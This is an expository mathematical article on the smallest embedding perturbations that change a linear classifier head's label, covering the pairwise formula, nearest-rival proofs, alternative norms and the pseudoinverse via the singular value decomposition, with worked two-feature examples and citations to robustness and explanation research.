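# Minimum-norm perturbations of a linear classifier's embedding: the pseudoinverse solution and the limits of linear approximation

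## What does it mean to flip a linear classifier's label by moving an embedding?

A linear classifier sorts vectors into classes. For each class, it computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and adds a constant, and the class with the highest total becomes the label. Most deep networks that classify images or text end in a layer of this kind. The earlier layers turn the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of often several hundred numbers, which is the last layer's only input. For the last layer alone, we can calculate exactly how far this list would have to move to change the label, using only the list and the layer's weights and constants. For a deep network as a whole, we can usually only estimate the distance to a label change.

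*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) splits a network into a feature extractor and a linear head. The head receives the embedding h, a vector of K numbers called features. For each class k, the head has a weight vector w_k and a constant a_k, called the bias. It gives the class a score, called the logit, of w_k·h + a_k, where w_k·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The weight vectors form the rows of the weight matrix W. In ViT-B/16, an image model, the embedding has 768 features and the head has 1,000 classes (*A Canary in the Neural Mine*, 2026), so W holds 768,000 numbers. Many networks also turn the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, which keeps their order and so never changes the label.

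The gap between two classes is the amount by which one logit exceeds the other. It differs from the distance to the boundary, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the embedding is far from the boundary. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls the gap between the highest and second-highest logits the logit margin, and the length of the smallest input change that alters the prediction the input margin. Multiplying every weight and bias in the head by ten makes every gap ten times larger, but every embedding keeps its label, so distances to the boundary don't change.

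We usually measure the size of a perturbation δ, the vector added to the embedding, by its Euclidean norm, √(δ₁² + … + δ_K²), which is ordinary straight-line length. *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack* (Chan, 2020) lists alternatives: the number of entries that change, the sum of their absolute sizes, and the largest absolute size. These suit other purposes, such as modeling an attacker who can change only a few pixels, and give different "smallest" changes. Of these measures, the Euclidean norm is the one that makes the shortest path to a flat boundary perpendicular to it, and it is also the norm that the pseudoinverse solution minimizes.

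### An example with two features

For example, a head with two features, three classes and zero biases could have weight vectors w₁ = (2, 0), w₂ = (0, 2) and w₃ = (1.5, 1.5). The embedding h = (4, 1) then has logits 8, 2 and 7.5, so the head predicts class 1, with a gap of 0.5 over class 3 and 6 over class 2.

Two classes i and j tie wherever (w_i − w_j)·h + a_i − a_j = 0. This equation describes a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. Class i scores higher on one side of it and class j on the other. The region where class i wins is therefore the intersection of several half-spaces, one for each rival class, which makes it a polyhedron, possibly unbounded. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor and Eckert) proves that each region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays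 inside it. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for the last layer of a deep network, provided that the labels are the network's own predictions and not the true classes of the data.

In the example, the three regions are wedges that meet at the origin because the biases are zero. With the first feature on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, class 3 has the narrowest wedge, at the upper right between the rays from the origin through (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both features are positive there, and neither is more than three times the other. Class 1's wedge runs clockwise from the ray through (3, 1), across the lower right, to the ray through (−1, −1). Class 2's wedge is the mirror image of class 1's, at the top and left. The embedding (4, 1) is just inside class 1's wedge, since class 3 begins directly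 above it at a height of 4/3.

| Embedding | Logit of class 1 | Logit of class 2 | Logit of class 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 8 | 2 | 7.5 | 1 |
| (4, 1.5) | 8 | 3 | 8.25 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| (0.5, 2) | 1 | 4 | 3.75 | 2 |

Classes 1 and 2 tie at the point (2, 2), but class 3 scores higher than both, so the point is well inside class 3's wedge. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) excludes such points by defining a boundary point as one where two classes tie for the highest score. Ngnawé and colleagues instead define a hyperplane for each pair of classes, regardless of how the other classes score. The difference is harmless with two classes but can cause mistakes with three or more, because a move that makes the target class tie with the originally predicted class may leave both scoring well below a third.

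### Three versions of "smallest change"

In the loosest version of the problem, any new label counts. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this version to define a classifier's robustness at a point as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label there. In the example, adding (0, 0.5) to h gives (4, 1.5), where class 3 has the highest score, 8.25, and the runner-up has 8. This is a valid flip of length 0.5, but a shorter one exists.

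Someone may instead want a particular label, such as class 2. Class 3's wedge lies between h and class 2's region, so overtaking class 1 isn't enough, as (2, 2) showed. The target's logit must be at least as large as every other class's, which gives one linear inequality for each rival, and all of them must hold at once. Adding (−3.5, 1) to h satisfies them, because at (0.5, 2) class 2 has a logit of 4, against 1 and 3.75 for the others. This move is about seven times as long as the flip to class 3.

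Chan notes that the region of a chosen class is convex while its complement is not, and concludes that the chosen-label problem is easier to analyse. This is somewhat misleading for a linear head. An embedding leaves its region by crossing any one boundary, so one can compute the distance to each boundary separately and take the smallest. Entering a chosen region may require satisfying several inequalities at once. Convexity guarantees that the shortest perturbation that does this is unique, but it doesn't provide a formula for it.

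The third version requires a chosen label to win by a margin. On the boundary, two logits are equal and the label depends on how the software breaks ties. If a tie keeps the old label, no shortest flip exists, because any move that crosses the boundary can be shortened slightly and still cross it. Ngnawé and colleagues use the limit that the lengths approach, while Chan counts a tie as success. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, requires the target's logit to exceed every other logit by at least a safety margin ε. Because ε is a difference between logits rather than a distance, its practical meaning depends on the scale of the weights. The point (0.5, 2), where class 2 leads class 3 by 0.25, meets the requirement for ε = 0.25 but not for ε = 0.5.

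### Who computes these distances

Much of the interest in minimum-norm perturbations comes from people who measure robustness. A change to the input that a person would not notice can change a deep network's label, and the length of the shortest such change is a natural score for how vulnerable a given decision is. Benchmarks have often instead fixed one perturbation size and counted the inputs that survive an attack of that size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for estimating the minimum distance for each input and plotting the fraction of inputs that survive at every size, because rankings at a single size are unstable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 defences moved by at least five places when the size departed from the benchmark's reference value for the Euclidean norm.

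An attacker wants to find the perturbation itself, and often wants it to produce a particular label. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a pharmaceutical advertiser who would rather disguise spam as a lifestyle message than as a political one, because lifestyle readers are more likely to be customers. They tested this on a linear classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, trying to disguise an advertisement as a post on each of the other topics. They measured the size of a perturbation by the sum of absolute changes, not by Euclidean length.

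The same minimisation is also used to explain decisions. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to a case's features that alters the system's output, for instance by turning an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, note that a counterfactual also shows how close the case is to the decision boundary. However, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) objects that adversarial perturbations may flip the prediction but rarely correspond to anything meaningful or actionable in the world. The minimisation does not require the change to be meaningful, so whether it is depends on the features.

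Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to supply it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a set of concepts specified in advance by people, then predict the label from those concepts alone. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the label depends on the input only through the concepts, a radiologist who thinks that a "bone spur" is an image artefact can overwrite that value and see whether the grade changes. The bird model's second stage was a single linear layer, so its concept vector is an embedding in the sense above, with a name for every feature. The arthritis model's second stage was a small three-layer network, so the linear formulas would be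 approximations even at the level of concepts.

A minimum-norm perturbation in a concept bottleneck model can be described in words, such as slightly lowering "curved beak" and slightly raising "long tail" to change the predicted species. Koh and colleagues specify that such a description concerns the concept values inside the model, not whether a real bird with a different beak would belong to another species. Research on these models relies heavily on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found it in 72 of the 123 papers they surveyed. Sridhar worked with 15 of its species and used minimum-norm formulas both to measure a concept bottleneck model's weaknesses and to train against them. In that model, a feature extractor produces 512 numbers, a linear layer and a squashing function turn them into 312 concept values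 between 0 and 1, and a linear head takes those values as input. The head's embedding is therefore the vector of 312 concept values, not the 512 numbers.

### Moving the embedding and moving the input

A person can intervene on a concept bottleneck model by changing either its embedding or its input. Skirzyński and colleagues illustrate both with a model that detects signs of melanoma in pictures of skin. If the model wrongly detects dots, a user can set the value of "dots" to zero in the embedding and let the rest of the computation run. If the model misses dots that are there, the user can retouch the input picture until the model detects them.

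For the first kind, the linear formulas are exact. Adding δ to the embedding changes the logit of class k by w_k·δ, however large δ is, and the decision boundaries are flat everywhere. Researchers have also made direct edits to ordinary networks, whose features have no names. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes edits to the internal representation of a photograph in ResNet-18, an image network that had correctly labelled the photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. One trial removed the concept "road" and added "building"; a second replaced "building" with "airplane". In both trials, removing a concept left the label unchanged, and adding the new one changed it in a way that fitted human intuition, although the pixels stayed the same. These edits were not the shortest possible, and they show only that people do move internal representations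 in practice.

Changing the input is harder because the pixels reach the head through a nonlinear feature extractor. A boundary is still the set of inputs at which two logits are equal, as Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define it in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, but its shape is different. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that a label's region in the input space of a nonlinear classifier is no longer a polyhedron. For networks built from rectifiers, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes the region as a union of polyhedra, which may be disconnected. Finding the nearest point of another region then means searching among a great many pieces of boundary, and Paiton and colleagues call an exact solution infeasible for deep networks. Practitioners therefore rely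 on search. Scionis and colleagues say that the input problem has no closed-form solution and that each solver returns an upper bound on the true minimum, so a network may be easier to fool than the measured distance suggests, but not harder.

The distinction disappears when there is no feature extractor. The newsgroup classifier that Xiao and colleagues attacked took a vector of 61,188 word counts as input, so its embedding and input were the same. The researchers could therefore find the true minimum cost for comparison by solving the problem with its linear constraints.

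## What is the smallest move that lets one class overtake another?

For two classes, a single linear inequality determines which one scores higher, and a few lines of algebra give the shortest perturbation that reverses their order.

Let y be the predicted class and t the class that should overtake it. At the embedding h, class y leads by gap = (w_y − w_t)·h + a_y − a_t, a positive number. Since δ changes the logit of each class k by w_k·δ, class t draws level or moves ahead when

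(w_t − w_y)·δ ≥ gap.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so (w_t − w_y)·δ ≤ ‖w_t − w_y‖ ‖δ‖. Any δ that closes the gap must therefore have a length of at least gap / ‖w_t − w_y‖. The two sides of Cauchy–Schwarz are equal only when the vectors point the same way, so a δ of exactly this length has to be a positive multiple of w_t − w_y. Only one multiple fits:

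δ = gap · (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖².

This is the pairwise solution. The biases affect its length, through the gap, but not its direction. If two classes have identical weight vectors, no perturbation can change the gap between them, and the formula divides by zero.

Su, Li and Cui (2022) use geometry to reach the same result for two classes in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*. The perturbations that close the gap form a half-space that does not contain the origin, and the shortest is the foot of the perpendicular from the origin to the half-space's boundary.

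In the example with h = (4, 1), class 1 leads class 3 by 0.5, and w₃ − w₁ = (−0.5, 1.5), whose squared length is 2.5. The step is 0.5 · (−0.5, 1.5) / 2.5 = (−0.1, 0.3), which has length 0.316. It moves h to (3.9, 1.3), where classes 1 and 3 both have a logit of 7.8 and class 2 has 2.6. Moving any further in the same direction puts class 3 ahead. The upward move of 0.5 that also changed the prediction to class 3 was more than 1.5 times as long.

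### Why a small gap can hide a long distance

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) compares the length formula to a travel time. The gap is the distance to cover, and ‖w_t − w_y‖ is the speed, the fastest rate at which the gap can shrink per unit of movement. When two classes have nearly identical weight vectors, the speed is low, so closing even a tiny gap may take a long move.

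Suppose the example had a fourth class with weight vector (1.9, 0) and no bias. Its logit at (4, 1) would be 7.6, the second highest and only 0.4 below class 1's. But its weight vector is only 0.1 away from class 1's, so the distance to the boundary between them would be 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. The boundary between classes 1 and 3 is almost thirteen times nearer, even though class 3 has a lower logit.

(Readers who look up the lemma in which Melamed and colleagues state the formula should know that its printed version omits the biases and has the wrong sign. Taken literally, it moves the point deeper into its own region.)

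Ranking rival classes by logit gives the same order as ranking them by distance if all the weight vectors are equally far apart. Ngnawé and colleagues state this condition before using the gap between the top two logits as a stand-in for distance. They cite Papyan and colleagues (2020), who found that training a network far beyond the point of zero training error pushes the weight vectors towards a simplex, a symmetrical arrangement in which every pair is the same distance apart. Ngnawé and colleagues note that networks don't quite reach this arrangement in practice.

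Melamed and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in image networks, where the formula is only an approximation because the perturbation applies to the pixels. AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, directs its targeted attacks at the nine rival classes with the highest logits. The researchers' method, MALT, takes the top 100 and divides each gap by the corresponding speed, which it estimates from the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels, then attacks the nine classes with the smallest ratios. For two photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, AutoAttack failed while MALT succeeded with targets that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

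Such cases are rare, however. One network trained to resist attacks still classified 59.90% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack and 59.84% under MALT, a difference of three images in 5,000. MALT's practical advantage was speed. Because it chose its targets better, it matched AutoAttack's four kinds of attack with just one and ran about five times faster on ImageNet.

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its feature vector with one text vector per class, after scaling all the vectors to length one. The text vectors act as the rows of W, and the biases are zero. In *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use Cauchy–Schwarz to prove that two classes keep their order under any perturbation shorter than the gap in similarity divided by the distance between their text vectors. They study self-training, in which CLIP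 learns from its own predictions on unlabelled images. The features drift between rounds, and an image close to a boundary may keep switching labels.

On a dataset of flowers, they also compared the text vectors with class vectors made by averaging two labelled photographs per class. Before training, the average gap between the top two classes was 0.018 with the text vectors and 0.028 with the photograph vectors, about 1.6 times as large. The average distance to a label switch rose from 0.226 to 0.976, more than fourfold.

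Liu and colleagues found these distances by iterative search, not with the formula, which weakens the apparent evidence that the gap understates a difference in distance. A rough check suggests that the method matters. Easily confused flower names in this dataset have an average similarity of 0.85, which puts their text vectors about 0.55 apart. Dividing the average gap of 0.018 by 0.55 gives a distance of about 0.03, well below 0.226. The comparison is loose because the averages cover different sets of images and the search may have used features that were not scaled to length one. Still, the fourfold increase is probably best read as a sign of greater stability, not as a measured ratio of minimum distances.

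For some purposes the logit gap itself is the right quantity. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) examines how storing a classifier's weights at lower precision affects its predictions. If this changes every logit by at most η, a correct prediction stays correct whenever its logit leads all others by more than 2η, because that logit can fall by at most η and a rival's can rise by at most η. This test doesn't use the weight vectors, because the error is already in units of logits. To judge whether a shifted boundary might cross a particular input, the paper compares the size of the shift with the pairwise distance, which it computes using the gradient of the gap in place of the difference between weight vectors.

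### The nearest of all rivals

If any new label will do, the shortest pairwise step should be the answer. This needs proof when there are several classes, because a third class might score higher at the end of that step, just as class 3 did at (2, 2), where classes 1 and 2 tied.

It can't, and the reason is again Cauchy–Schwarz. Write gap_k for y's lead over class k, and let r be the smallest of the distances gap_k / ‖w_k − w_y‖. For any perturbation shorter than r and any rival k,

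(w_k − w_y)·δ ≤ ‖w_k − w_y‖ ‖δ‖ < ‖w_k − w_y‖ · r ≤ gap_k.

Class y therefore keeps a positive lead over every rival under any perturbation shorter than r, so no such perturbation changes the label. The step to the nearest rival has length exactly r, and at its end that rival's logit equals y's. By the same inequality, with ≤ in place of <, no other class has a higher logit than y there. The two classes tie for the highest logit, so the endpoint lies on the boundary of y's region, and r is exactly the distance from h to that boundary.

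In the example, the embedding is 0.316 from the boundary with class 3 and 6 / √8 = 2.121 from the boundary with class 2. It can therefore move up to 0.316 in any direction without losing its label, and the shortest move that flips the label is (−0.1, 0.3).

This is the linear case of DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as projecting the point onto the nearest face of the surrounding polyhedron. One pass over the rival classes gives the answer for a linear classifier, but the algorithm has to repeat the step for a deep network.

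Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, also presents the attack as a projection, but his slide on attacks that accept any new label appears to contain a mistake. It requires the old class to score no higher than the lowest of the other classes, when tying with the highest is enough. In the example, the printed condition would force class 1 into last place.

Su and colleagues prove the nearest-rival result for linear support vector machines, which are classifiers trained to favour a wide empty band between the classes. Their multi-class version has no biases, so the distance to the boundary with class k is the length of h times the cosine of the angle between h and w_y − w_k. The nearest rival is therefore the class with the largest angle. In the example, which also has no biases, the angle is 85.6° for class 3 and 59.0° for class 2, so class 3 is nearer. With biases, the angles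 alone don't determine the nearest rival, and one has to compare the distances themselves.

Su and colleagues also measured how small these perturbations are when the classifier reads pixels directly. For a two-class classifier separating handwritten zeros from ones, the average perturbation was 1.74, about a fifth of the average length of an image vector. For one separating photographs of dogs and trucks, it was 0.13, less than half a percent of the average length. They attribute the difference in visibility to the number of features, 784 for the digits and 3,072 for the photographs. That may be part of the reason, but a linear classifier can also separate zeros from ones far more cleanly than dogs from trucks. The formula took about half a millisecond per digit on a laptop.

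### Margins and other norms

The pairwise solution ends in a tie, so in practice people go slightly further. Su and colleagues add a small ε to the gap, which gives

δ = (gap + ε) · (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²

and leaves class t ahead of class y by exactly ε. For ε = 0.25, the step to class 3 becomes (−0.15, 0.45), with a length of 0.474. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead lengthen the finished perturbation by 2%, which for a linear classifier amounts to setting ε at 2% of the gap. Neither adjustment controls the lead over a third class, which may be smaller than ε.

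Overshooting far enough can carry the embedding into a third class's region. In the example, continuing in the direction of (−0.1, 0.3) leads through class 3's wedge and, after a total length of 5.8, into class 2's. Overshooting can't bring back the old label in a linear head, because the gap between the two classes keeps changing at a constant rate along a straight line.

If a perturbation's size is measured by a norm other than Euclidean length, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. It states that (w_t − w_y)·δ is at most the norm of δ times the dual norm of w_t − w_y, so the smallest size is the gap divided by that dual norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the largest absolute change and the sum of absolute changes are duals of each other.

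Chan works through the case where a perturbation's size is its largest absolute change to any feature. The usual method of setting derivatives to zero fails because this norm has corners, so he derives a lower bound from Hölder's inequality and gives a perturbation that attains it. That perturbation changes every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that helps one class overtake the other. If size is instead the sum of absolute changes, the smallest perturbation changes only the feature with the largest weight difference between the classes.

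| Measure to minimise | Step to class 3 | Size by that measure | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Largest absolute change | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.354 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (0, 0.333) | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The proof for the nearest rival also works for any of these norms, although the nearest rival itself may change. Suppose two rivals have equal gaps and weight differences of (3, 0) and (2, 2). The rival with (3, 0) is nearer in Euclidean length, because its weight difference has length 3 and the other's has length about 2.83. If we instead measure a perturbation by its largest absolute change, the rival with (2, 2) is nearer, because the entries of its weight difference add up to 4 rather than 3.

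These formulas are older than research on adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) derived a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. He used it to train classifiers by choosing the plane that minimised the total distance from the misclassified points to the plane. He showed that finding this plane is computationally hard for most norms, even though the distance to any given plane is easy to compute.

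In 2012, Xiao and colleagues proved a result for multi-class linear classifiers that corresponds to the last row of the table. If changes to every feature carry the same penalty per unit, and the limits on the features' values don't interfere, changing a single feature is enough to reach the nearest class with the minimum penalty. This mattered because their attacker could see only the classifier's labels, not its weights. The result let the attacker search for the boundary one feature at a time. The dual-norm argument extends the result to unequal penalties, where the feature to change is the one that closes the gap most per unit of penalty.

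### When the label has to be a particular one

The pairwise solution may not make a chosen target the predicted class, because a third class can have a higher logit. In the example, class 2's logit is 6 below class 1's and w₂ − w₁ = (−2, 2), so the pairwise step is 6 · (−2, 2) / 8 = (−1.5, 1.5), with a length of 2.121. This step moves the embedding to (2.5, 2.5), where the logits are 5, 5 and 7.5. Class 2 now ties with class 1, but the classifier predicts class 3.

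Adding a small ε doesn't help, because class 2 still scores 2.5 below the new top class. With more than two classes, the move has to reach the boundary of the target class's region, so Chan's advice that reaching the boundary is enough holds only for that boundary.

The pairwise length, gap / ‖w_t − w_y‖, is still a lower bound on the length of any perturbation that makes class t the winner, because such a perturbation must at least bring t level with class y. For class 2, this bound is 2.121, and the shortest perturbation that produces the class has a length of 3.479.

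Checking whether the bound is exact takes one more evaluation of the head. If no third class scores above the target at the end of the pairwise step, that step is the shortest that reaches the target's region. If a third class does score higher, as class 3 does here, the calculation must also include that class's inequality.

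## What does the pseudoinverse compute, and how is it obtained from the singular value decomposition?

When a third class can still outscore the target class t, the perturbation δ must satisfy several constraints at once. The constraint matrix A has one row, w_t − w_k, for each other class k, and the vector g lists how far each of those classes' scores exceeds t's at the embedding h. The target scores at least as high as every other class when each entry of Aδ is at least as large as the matching entry of g.

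A common shortcut replaces these inequalities with the equations Aδ = g, which have a closed-form solution. Sridhar uses this shortcut for the concept bottleneck model of birds, multiplying the vector of gaps (plus a small margin) by a matrix A† called the pseudoinverse. The equations are stricter than the inequalities because they require the target's lead over each rival to equal the required amount, not just reach it, so the perturbation A†g may be longer than necessary.

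In the example with h = (4, 1) and class 2 as the target, A has the rows (−2, 2) and (−1.5, 0.5), and g = (6, 5.5). The two equations are −2δ₁ + 2δ₂ = 6 and −1.5δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ = 5.5. Their only solution is (−4, −1), which has length 4.123. It moves the embedding to (0, 0), where all three logits are zero.

Other heads give equations with infinitely many solutions, or with none. The pseudoinverse picks out a single vector in every case.

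### The shortest of many solutions

The pairwise problem already has infinitely many solutions. For class 3 to tie with class 1, δ must satisfy −0.5δ₁ + 1.5δ₂ = 0.5. The vectors (−0.1, 0.3), (0, 0.333) and (−1, 0) all do, and every solution has the form (−0.1, 0.3) + s(3, 1) for some number s. The direction (3, 1) is parallel to the boundary between the two classes, so moving that way doesn't change the gap between their scores. It is also perpendicular to (−0.1, 0.3), so any nonzero s makes the perturbation longer.

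The same argument works for any matrix. The row space of A consists of all weighted sums of its rows, and the null space consists of all vectors n with An = 0, which are the vectors perpendicular to every row. Every δ splits in exactly one way into a row-space part p and a null-space part n. Since An = 0, we have Aδ = Ap, and since the parts are perpendicular, ‖δ‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖n‖². If δ solves the equations, p solves them too and is shorter unless n is zero.

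Only one solution can lie in the row space, because the difference between two such solutions would lie in both the row space and the null space. These spaces are perpendicular, so the difference must be zero. The solution in the row space is therefore the shortest.

To find it, write the row-space vector as Aᵀz, where the entries of z are the weights on the rows. The equations become AAᵀz = g. If no row of A is a weighted sum of the others, a condition known as full row rank, AAᵀ has an inverse and

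δ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹g.

With a single rival y, A has one row and AAᵀ is the number ‖w_t − w_y‖², so the formula reduces to the pairwise solution. In the example with both rivals, AAᵀ has rows (8, 4) and (4, 2.5), which gives z = (−1.75, 5) and again δ = (−4, −1).

If the equations have an exact solution and g includes no extra margin, h + A†g is the nearest point to h at which all the classes tie. That point is the same whichever class is the target, so in the example the pseudoinverse gives (−4, −1) for class 3 as well as class 2.

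### Directions that change no gap

In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) study perturbations that leave a layer's output exactly unchanged, which they call harmless. For a linear layer, these perturbations form the null space of the weight matrix, whose dimension is the number of inputs minus the matrix's rank (the number of linearly independent rows). They also prove that, of all perturbations with the same effect on the layer's output, the one perpendicular to the null space is the unique shortest.

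They perturbed images rather than embeddings, using the null space of the network's first layer. On a ResNet-50 classifying CIFAR-10 images, they increased the size of each perturbation 32-fold. The error in the network's output rose from 0.12 to 5.0 with random noise, but with harmless perturbations it stayed below 10⁻¹⁴, which is within rounding error. They also used large harmless perturbations to disguise pictures from human viewers without reducing the network's accuracy.

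The label depends only on the gaps between logits, so it can stay the same even when the logits change. A perturbation that raises every logit by the same amount changes the output of the linear head but none of the gaps, and Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The null space of A therefore contains the null space of W and, for some heads, one more direction, which raises all the logits equally. Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, works with this larger space by subtracting the average logit from each one. Two embeddings that differ by a vector in this space get identical probabilities, however far apart they are.

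With C classes and K features, A has C − 1 rows, so its null space has at least K − (C − 1) dimensions. Sridhar's bird classifier has 312 concepts and 15 classes, so its null space has at least 298 dimensions. If we ignore the limits on concept values, a perturbation in this space can change hundreds of concepts by any amount without changing the ranking of the species. The shortest perturbation has no component in the null space.

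ViT-B/16's classification head has more classes than its 768 input features, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* points out that such a head can pass everything in the embedding to the logits, while a single score computed from the logits still loses nearly all of it. For example, the gap between two classes' logits doesn't change along any of the 767 directions perpendicular to the difference between their weight vectors. The highest softmax probability is also insensitive to 767 directions, but only for small moves, because the direction it responds to varies with the embedding.

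### From the singular value decomposition to A†

The formula with (AAᵀ)⁻¹ fails when one row of A is a weighted sum of the others, which always happens when there are more rivals than features. The singular value decomposition (SVD), A = UΣVᵀ, covers every case. The columns of V (v₁, v₂, …) are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of embeddings, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of gaps, which has one coordinate per rival. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

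This factorisation means that Av_i = σ_i u_i, so moving the embedding one unit along v_i changes the vector of gaps by σ_i units in the direction u_i. When σ_i is large, a short move along v_i has a large effect. If r of the singular values are positive, the first r columns of V span the row space and the rest span the null space.

In these coordinates the equations come apart. Write δ = Σ c_i v_i and g = Σ d_i u_i, where d_i = u_i·g. The squared error is then

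‖Aδ − g‖² = Σ_{i ≤ r} (σ_i c_i − d_i)² + Σ_{i > r} d_i².

The perturbation affects only the first sum, which falls to zero when c_i = d_i/σ_i for every i up to r. The remaining coefficients of δ belong to the null space. They don't change the error and can only add length, so the shortest choice sets them to zero. This gives

A†g = Σ_{i ≤ r} (u_i·g / σ_i) v_i, or A† = VΣ†Uᵀ,

where Σ† is the transpose of Σ with every positive singular value replaced by its reciprocal. Higham (2023), in *What Is the Pseudoinverse of a Matrix?*, calls the result the most important property of the pseudoinverse: A†g makes the error as small as possible and is the shortest vector that does so.

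The shape of A largely determines which case applies. The table assumes independent rows in the first case and independent columns in the last.

| Shape of A | Solutions of Aδ = g | A† | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features than rivals | Infinitely many | Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ | Bird classifier, 14 × 312 |
| Square and invertible | One | A⁻¹ | Example with target 2, 2 × 2 |
| More rivals than features | Usually none | (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ | ViT-B/16, 999 × 768 |

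Beggas proves a condition that explains the last row. A head without biases can produce every pattern of logit gaps only if the feature space has C − 1 dimensions outside the null space, which requires at least C − 1 features. Since 768 is less than 999, ViT-B/16 cannot produce some patterns, and an exact tie among all 1,000 classes may be one of them. When a pattern is impossible, the pseudoinverse returns the least-squares solution, which minimises the sum of the squared errors in the gaps.

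The compromise can leave the target well below first place. Suppose we add a fourth class to the example, with weight vector (1.9, 0) and a bias of 0.3. For target 2, this adds the row (−1.9, 2) to A and the entry 5.9 to g, and the resulting three equations in two unknowns have no solution. The least-squares answer is about (−3.95, −0.87). After this move, class 2 leads class 1 by 0.149 but trails class 3 by 0.015 and class 4 by 0.146, so it comes third. This happens because least squares penalizes an unneeded lead over class 1 as much as an equal shortfall against class 4.

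### Moore, Bjerhammar and Penrose

Ben-Israel and Greville (2001), in *Generalized Inverses*, trace the pseudoinverse to 1903, when Fredholm described one for integral operators. E. H. Moore defined one for matrices, which he called the general reciprocal, and presented it to the American Mathematical Society in 1920. The details appeared only in 1935, after his death. Ben-Israel (2002) writes in *The Moore of the Moore–Penrose Inverse* that Moore's notation was so complicated that only very dedicated readers could follow it, and that his work was soon forgotten. Moore described all the solutions of solvable equations but didn't consider equations without a solution.

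Arne Bjerhammar, a geodesist, rediscovered the pseudoinverse in 1951. *Arne Bjerhammar* (2021) credits him with introducing generalised inverses into geodetic adjustment, which reconciles survey measurements that don't quite agree. Surveyors usually have more measurements than unknowns, so they normally need a least-squares solution.

Roger Penrose rediscovered the pseudoinverse in 1955. He showed that A† is the only matrix X that satisfies four conditions: AXA = A, XAX = X, and both AX and XA are symmetric (for real matrices). Under these conditions, XA removes the null-space part of a perturbation, and AX replaces g with the nearest set of gaps that some perturbation can produce. Ben-Israel (1986), in *Generalized inverses of matrices*, counted about 2,000 articles and 15 books on the subject.

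### Where the length comes from

The SVD also shows which directions make a perturbation long. In the example with target 2, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ are 10.104 and 0.396, and the singular values are their square roots, 3.18 and 0.63. The columns of U are the corresponding unit eigenvectors, (0.885, 0.466) and (−0.466, 0.885), and each v_i is Aᵀu_i/σ_i.

| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
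| Singular value σ_i | 3.18 | 0.63 |
| Embedding direction v_i | (−0.777, 0.630) | (−0.630, −0.777) |
| Component of g, u_i·g | 7.87 | 2.07 |
| Length contributed, u_i·g / σ_i | 2.48 | 3.30 |

Most of the perturbation's length comes from the weak direction, even though most of g lies along the strong one. This is because a unit move along the weak direction, which lowers both features together, changes the gaps only a fifth as much as a unit move along the strong direction. The two contributions are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to 17, the squared length of (−4, −1).

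Dropping the weak direction would shorten the perturbation from 4.123 to 2.48, but the classifier would then predict class 3 instead of class 2. The truncated perturbation, about (−1.92, 1.56), moves h to (2.08, 2.56), where the logits are 4.15, 5.12 and 6.96. The discarded component of g was small, but it held most of the change still needed to close the gap between the logits of classes 2 and 3.

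A gentler method is Tikhonov damping, which minimises ‖Aδ − g‖² + λ‖δ‖² for some λ > 0. In the SVD formula, it replaces each factor 1/σ_i with σ_i/(σ_i² + λ). If λ is small, this hardly changes the strong directions, but it shrinks the weak ones, halving the contribution of any direction with σ_i² = λ. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches A†g.

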